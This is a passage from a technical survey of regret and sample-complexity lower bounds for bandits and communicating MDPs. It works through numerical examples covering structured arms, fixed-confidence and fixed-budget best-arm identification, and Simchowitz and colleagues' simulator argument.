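subject to: the sum over a of c(a) · KL(P_a, Q_a) is at least 1 for every confusing Q.

If the arms are unrelated, the hardest confusing instances each raise a single arm. The constraint for arm a is then c(a) ≥ 1/KL(P_a, P_best), which gives the Lai–Robbins bound again. At the other extreme, the learner in the minimax proof's two-coin problem knows the two probabilities but not which coin has which. No instance is confusing there, because swapping the coins also changes the probability of the coin that was better. The bound is therefore zero, and a good learner's regret stays bounded as T grows.

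A case in between shows how much the structure can matter. Suppose three arms have mean rewards u, v and 0.99u + 0.02v, where u and v are unknown, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. If u = 1 and v = 0, the means are 1, 0 and 0.99. The learner can estimate u without regret by playing arm 1, which is the best arm, so it only has to rule out values of v above 0.5, which would make arm 3 better than arm 1.

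- With arm 2, this takes 8 · ln T pulls, each with a loss of 1, for a regret of 8 · ln T.
- With arm 3, it takes 20,000 · ln T pulls, each with a loss of 0.01, for a regret of 200 · ln T.

The best plan is to learn about v using only arm 2, clearly the worst arm. If the learner didn't know how the arms were related, its regret would be at least 202 · ln T. Optimistic algorithms such as LinUCB stop pulling arm 2 once it can no longer be the best. They then have to learn about v from arm 3, so their regret is at least about 150 · ln T.

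### Finding the best arm with fixed confidence

In best-arm identification with fixed confidence, the learner chooses when to stop sampling and then names the arm it judges best. The rewards it collects while sampling don't count toward its performance. On every instance in the class, its probability of naming a wrong arm must be at most δ. This requirement replaces consistency, since it excludes an algorithm that always names arm 3.

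Let E be the event that the learner names the best arm of P, and let Q be any instance with a different best arm. Then P(E) is at least 1 − δ and Q(E) is at most δ, so the stopping-time inequality gives

sum over arms a of E_P[N_a] · KL(P_a, Q_a) ≥ kl(1 − δ, δ).

For two Gaussian arms with variance 1, means that differ by 0.1, and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.65. The resulting bound depends on the choice of Q.

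If Q moves the better arm just below the other, each pull of the better arm adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to the divergence, so the learner must pull that arm at least 2.65/0.005 = 530 times. Raising the worse arm just above the better one gives the same bound for the worse arm, for a total of 1,060 pulls. A better choice of Q moves both means to the midpoint, with their order slightly reversed. Each mean then shifts by only about 0.05, so each pull of either arm adds about 0.00125, and the learner needs at least 2.65/0.00125, or about 2,100, samples on average.

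This bound has the right constant for small δ. A rule Robbins published in 1970 samples both arms equally often and stops once their averages are far enough apart. As δ tends to zero, it needs about 800 · ln(1/δ) samples for this gap, which matches the lower bound. If the learner knew both means but not their order, Wald's sequential test would need only a quarter as many.

Kaufmann and colleagues show that the learner should divide its samples between the two arms in proportion to their standard deviations. If the standard deviations are 1 and 3 and the gap is still 0.1, a learner that takes three quarters of its samples from the noisier arm needs about 3,200 · ln(1/δ) samples, while one that samples both arms equally needs about 4,000 · ln(1/δ).

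### Why a fixed budget is harder to analyse

With a fixed budget of n samples, the learner instead tries to minimize the probability of error. For two Gaussian arms with the same known variance, Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the best error probability shrinks like exp(−n · gap²/(8σ²)), and that sampling both arms equally attains this rate. The budget needed for a small error probability δ is therefore about the same as the average number of samples needed with fixed confidence.

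For moderate δ, the two problems still differ. With a gap of 0.1 and variance 1, about 1,080 samples are enough for an error of 5%. The fixed-confidence learner needs at least twice as many because it must also keep the error within 5% when the gap is smaller. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, fixed-confidence algorithms also used about twice as many samples as fixed-budget ones for the same error.

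With more arms or other rewards, the change of measure has to start from the wrong instance. Let P be the given instance and Q one with a different best arm. A good learner usually names the best arm of Q when it faces Q. The change of measure turns this into a lower bound on the probability of the same answer under P, where it is wrong. That probability is at least roughly

exp(−(sum over arms a of E_Q[N_a] · KL(Q_a, P_a))).

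The pull counts here are those under Q. With fixed confidence, every alternative Q constrains the same counts, E_P[N_a], so one can optimise over them. The counts under a fixed budget can differ for each Q, because the learner may divide its samples differently. For K Gaussian arms, Kaufmann and colleagues could therefore bound only the larger of two error probabilities, one on the given instance and one on a modified instance.

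Later results show that this difficulty isn't just a weakness of the proofs. Let H be the sum of 1/gap² over the inferior arms. Carpentier and Locatelli proved in 2016 that with a fixed budget of n samples, no algorithm achieves an error of about exp(−n/H) on all instances, even up to a constant in the exponent. On some instances, the exponent is smaller by a factor of order ln K. An error of exp(−n/H) would have matched the fixed-confidence setting, where the number of samples is proportional to H · ln(1/δ).

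Degenne proved in 2023 that even for two coins, no algorithm attains the best possible exponent on every instance. The best split of the samples depends on the coins' unknown probabilities, and a learner can't estimate it without using part of the budget. This problem therefore has no counterpart to the Lai–Robbins constant that one algorithm could match on every instance. In practice little is lost, because equal sampling is very close to the best split for two coins.

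### One given decision process

*The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) extends the Lai–Robbins bound to MDPs in which the learner can get from any state to any other. Here T is the number of steps instead of episodes, and the regret is T times the best long-run average reward minus the learner's total reward.

In an MDP where the optimal policy keeps returning to every state, the lower bound is a sum with one term for each suboptimal state-action pair, much as in a bandit. The learner visits every state anyway and can try a suboptimal action while it is there. In other MDPs, the learner has to leave the states where the optimal policy would keep it, and the bound is no longer such a sum.

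This happens even when the transition kernel is fixed and known and only the reward function can differ. The gap of a state-action pair is then the total reward lost by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. If μ(x) · ln T is the number of times that the learner explores the pair x, the regret is at least about ln T times the smallest possible sum of μ(x) · gap(x), under two conditions:

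- For every confusing reward function, the sum of μ(x) times the divergence between the two reward distributions at x is at least 1.
- The learner must enter each state as often as it leaves it.

One of Boone and Maillard's examples has two states and deterministic moves. A robot can stay at its base, where each step gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, or make a round trip to a second state. The step out gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3, and the step back does so with probability 2/3. The expected reward from a round trip is therefore 1/3 less than from staying at the base for two steps.

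For the round trip to be better than staying, the two probabilities would have to add up to more than 4/3. The hardest such alternative to rule out raises them to about 0.54 and 0.80. The divergence is then 0.130 per round trip, so the robot needs 7.7 · ln T round trips, and its regret is at least 2.6 · ln T.

Treating the steps separately gives a bound that is too small. The step back has a gap of zero, so a learner that could take it alone would sample it without limit. Only the step out would then be uncertain, and its probability would have to rise to 2/3. A change that large is easier to rule out, so the bound would be only 1.4 · ln T. But the robot can't come back more often than it goes out. The steps can't be treated separately because a confusing reward function can spread a small change over several steps, and the learner can't choose how often it visits each step independently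 of the others.

If the kernel is fixed and the class of reward functions is convex, each inferior policy adds one convex constraint. With 20 states and two actions in each, that makes about a million constraints. If the kernel is unknown, there is a continuum of constraints. Boone and Maillard prove that, for some discrete classes of MDPs, even checking whether a given exploration plan satisfies the constraints is coNP-hard.

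They also find a requirement that doesn't arise in bandits with a single best arm. If two routes are equally good, a consistent learner must use each of them more often than any fixed multiple of ln T as T grows. This is because a tiny increase in one route's rewards would make it the only optimal route, and no fixed multiple of ln T visits is enough to rule out every such increase.

Boone and Maillard conjectured that their bound is tight. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) proved this with an algorithm whose regret matches the bound's leading term on every communicating MDP.

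The bound also covers bandits with switching costs if we treat the current arm as the state. For fixed reward distributions, the switching cost doesn't affect the constant in front of ln T, because the learner can sample each inferior arm in long blocks.

### What the limit leaves out

Consistency restricts an algorithm only as T tends to infinity, so neither it nor the lower bound constrains what happens in the first billion rounds. Boone and Maillard note that Thompson sampling has less regret than the Lai–Robbins formula predicts even at large horizons. For bandits with bounded rewards, the next term after the logarithm is a negative multiple of ln ln T. For MDPs they conjecture that this term is positive, because the algorithm must keep using every optimal route.

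In best-arm identification, the corresponding limit is δ → 0. *The Simulator* (Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht, 2017) shows that this limit can be badly misleading for error probabilities such as 5%. In its example, the mean rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, and one arm has mean 0.9. Another arm could be the best only if the mean of the first were below 0.5. An oracle that suspects the right arm can therefore confirm its guess by sampling that arm alone. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 and δ = 0.05, the usual lower bound is only about 33 samples, however many arms there are. A learner without the oracle's knowledge must first find the arm, and with 10,000 arms it must try thousands of them on average.

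The usual bound leaves out the samples needed to discover which arms are worth sampling, because it compares the given instance with one alternative at a time and assumes the learner can choose its samples as if it already knew the instance. To account for these samples, Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the learner knows all the reward distributions but not which arm has which, and they average over a random order of the arms. Without the average, an algorithm that happened to test arm 1 first would be very fast whenever arm 1 was the best.

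They address this by comparing the learner's behaviour on simulated instances, which limits the information the learner can collect. The argument below assumes Gaussian rewards with variance 1.

1. In the instance P, arm i has the best distribution and arm j an inferior one. In Q, the two distributions are swapped.
2. In the simulated versions of P and Q, arms i and j give their true rewards for the first m pulls each. After that, both give rewards from the best distribution.
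3. The simulated instances differ only in the first m pulls of the two arms, so their divergence is at most m · gap², however long the learner goes on sampling.
4. Set m = ln(1/(4η))/gap² for some η between δ and ¼. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the learner's error probabilities on the two simulated instances add up to at least 2η.
5. On the real instances, they add up to at most 2δ. The difference can come only from runs in which the simulation departs from the real instance, which happens when the learner pulls the inferior arm more than m times.

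The learner therefore pulls each inferior arm more than m times with probability at least η − δ, averaged over the order of the arms. Summing this bound over the arms shows that, for δ up to 1/8, the learner needs a number of samples at least a constant times the sum of 1/gap², even though it knows all the means.

For example, suppose one of 10,000 arms has mean 0.1 and the others have mean 0, with δ = 0.05. The usual bound is 530 samples, enough to confirm a correct guess. By the new argument with η = 0.135, each inferior arm gets more than 61 pulls with probability at least 0.085, so the learner needs at least about 52,000 samples. Up to constants, the usual bound is larger only when ln(1/δ) exceeds the number of arms, which here means an error probability below about 10^(−4343).

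Simchowitz and colleagues also capture an effect of luck that comparisons with a single alternative miss. If one of n arms is better than the others by a fixed gap, the learner must sample that arm at least order ln(n)/gap² times, because with fewer samples some of the many other arms will have done just as well by chance.
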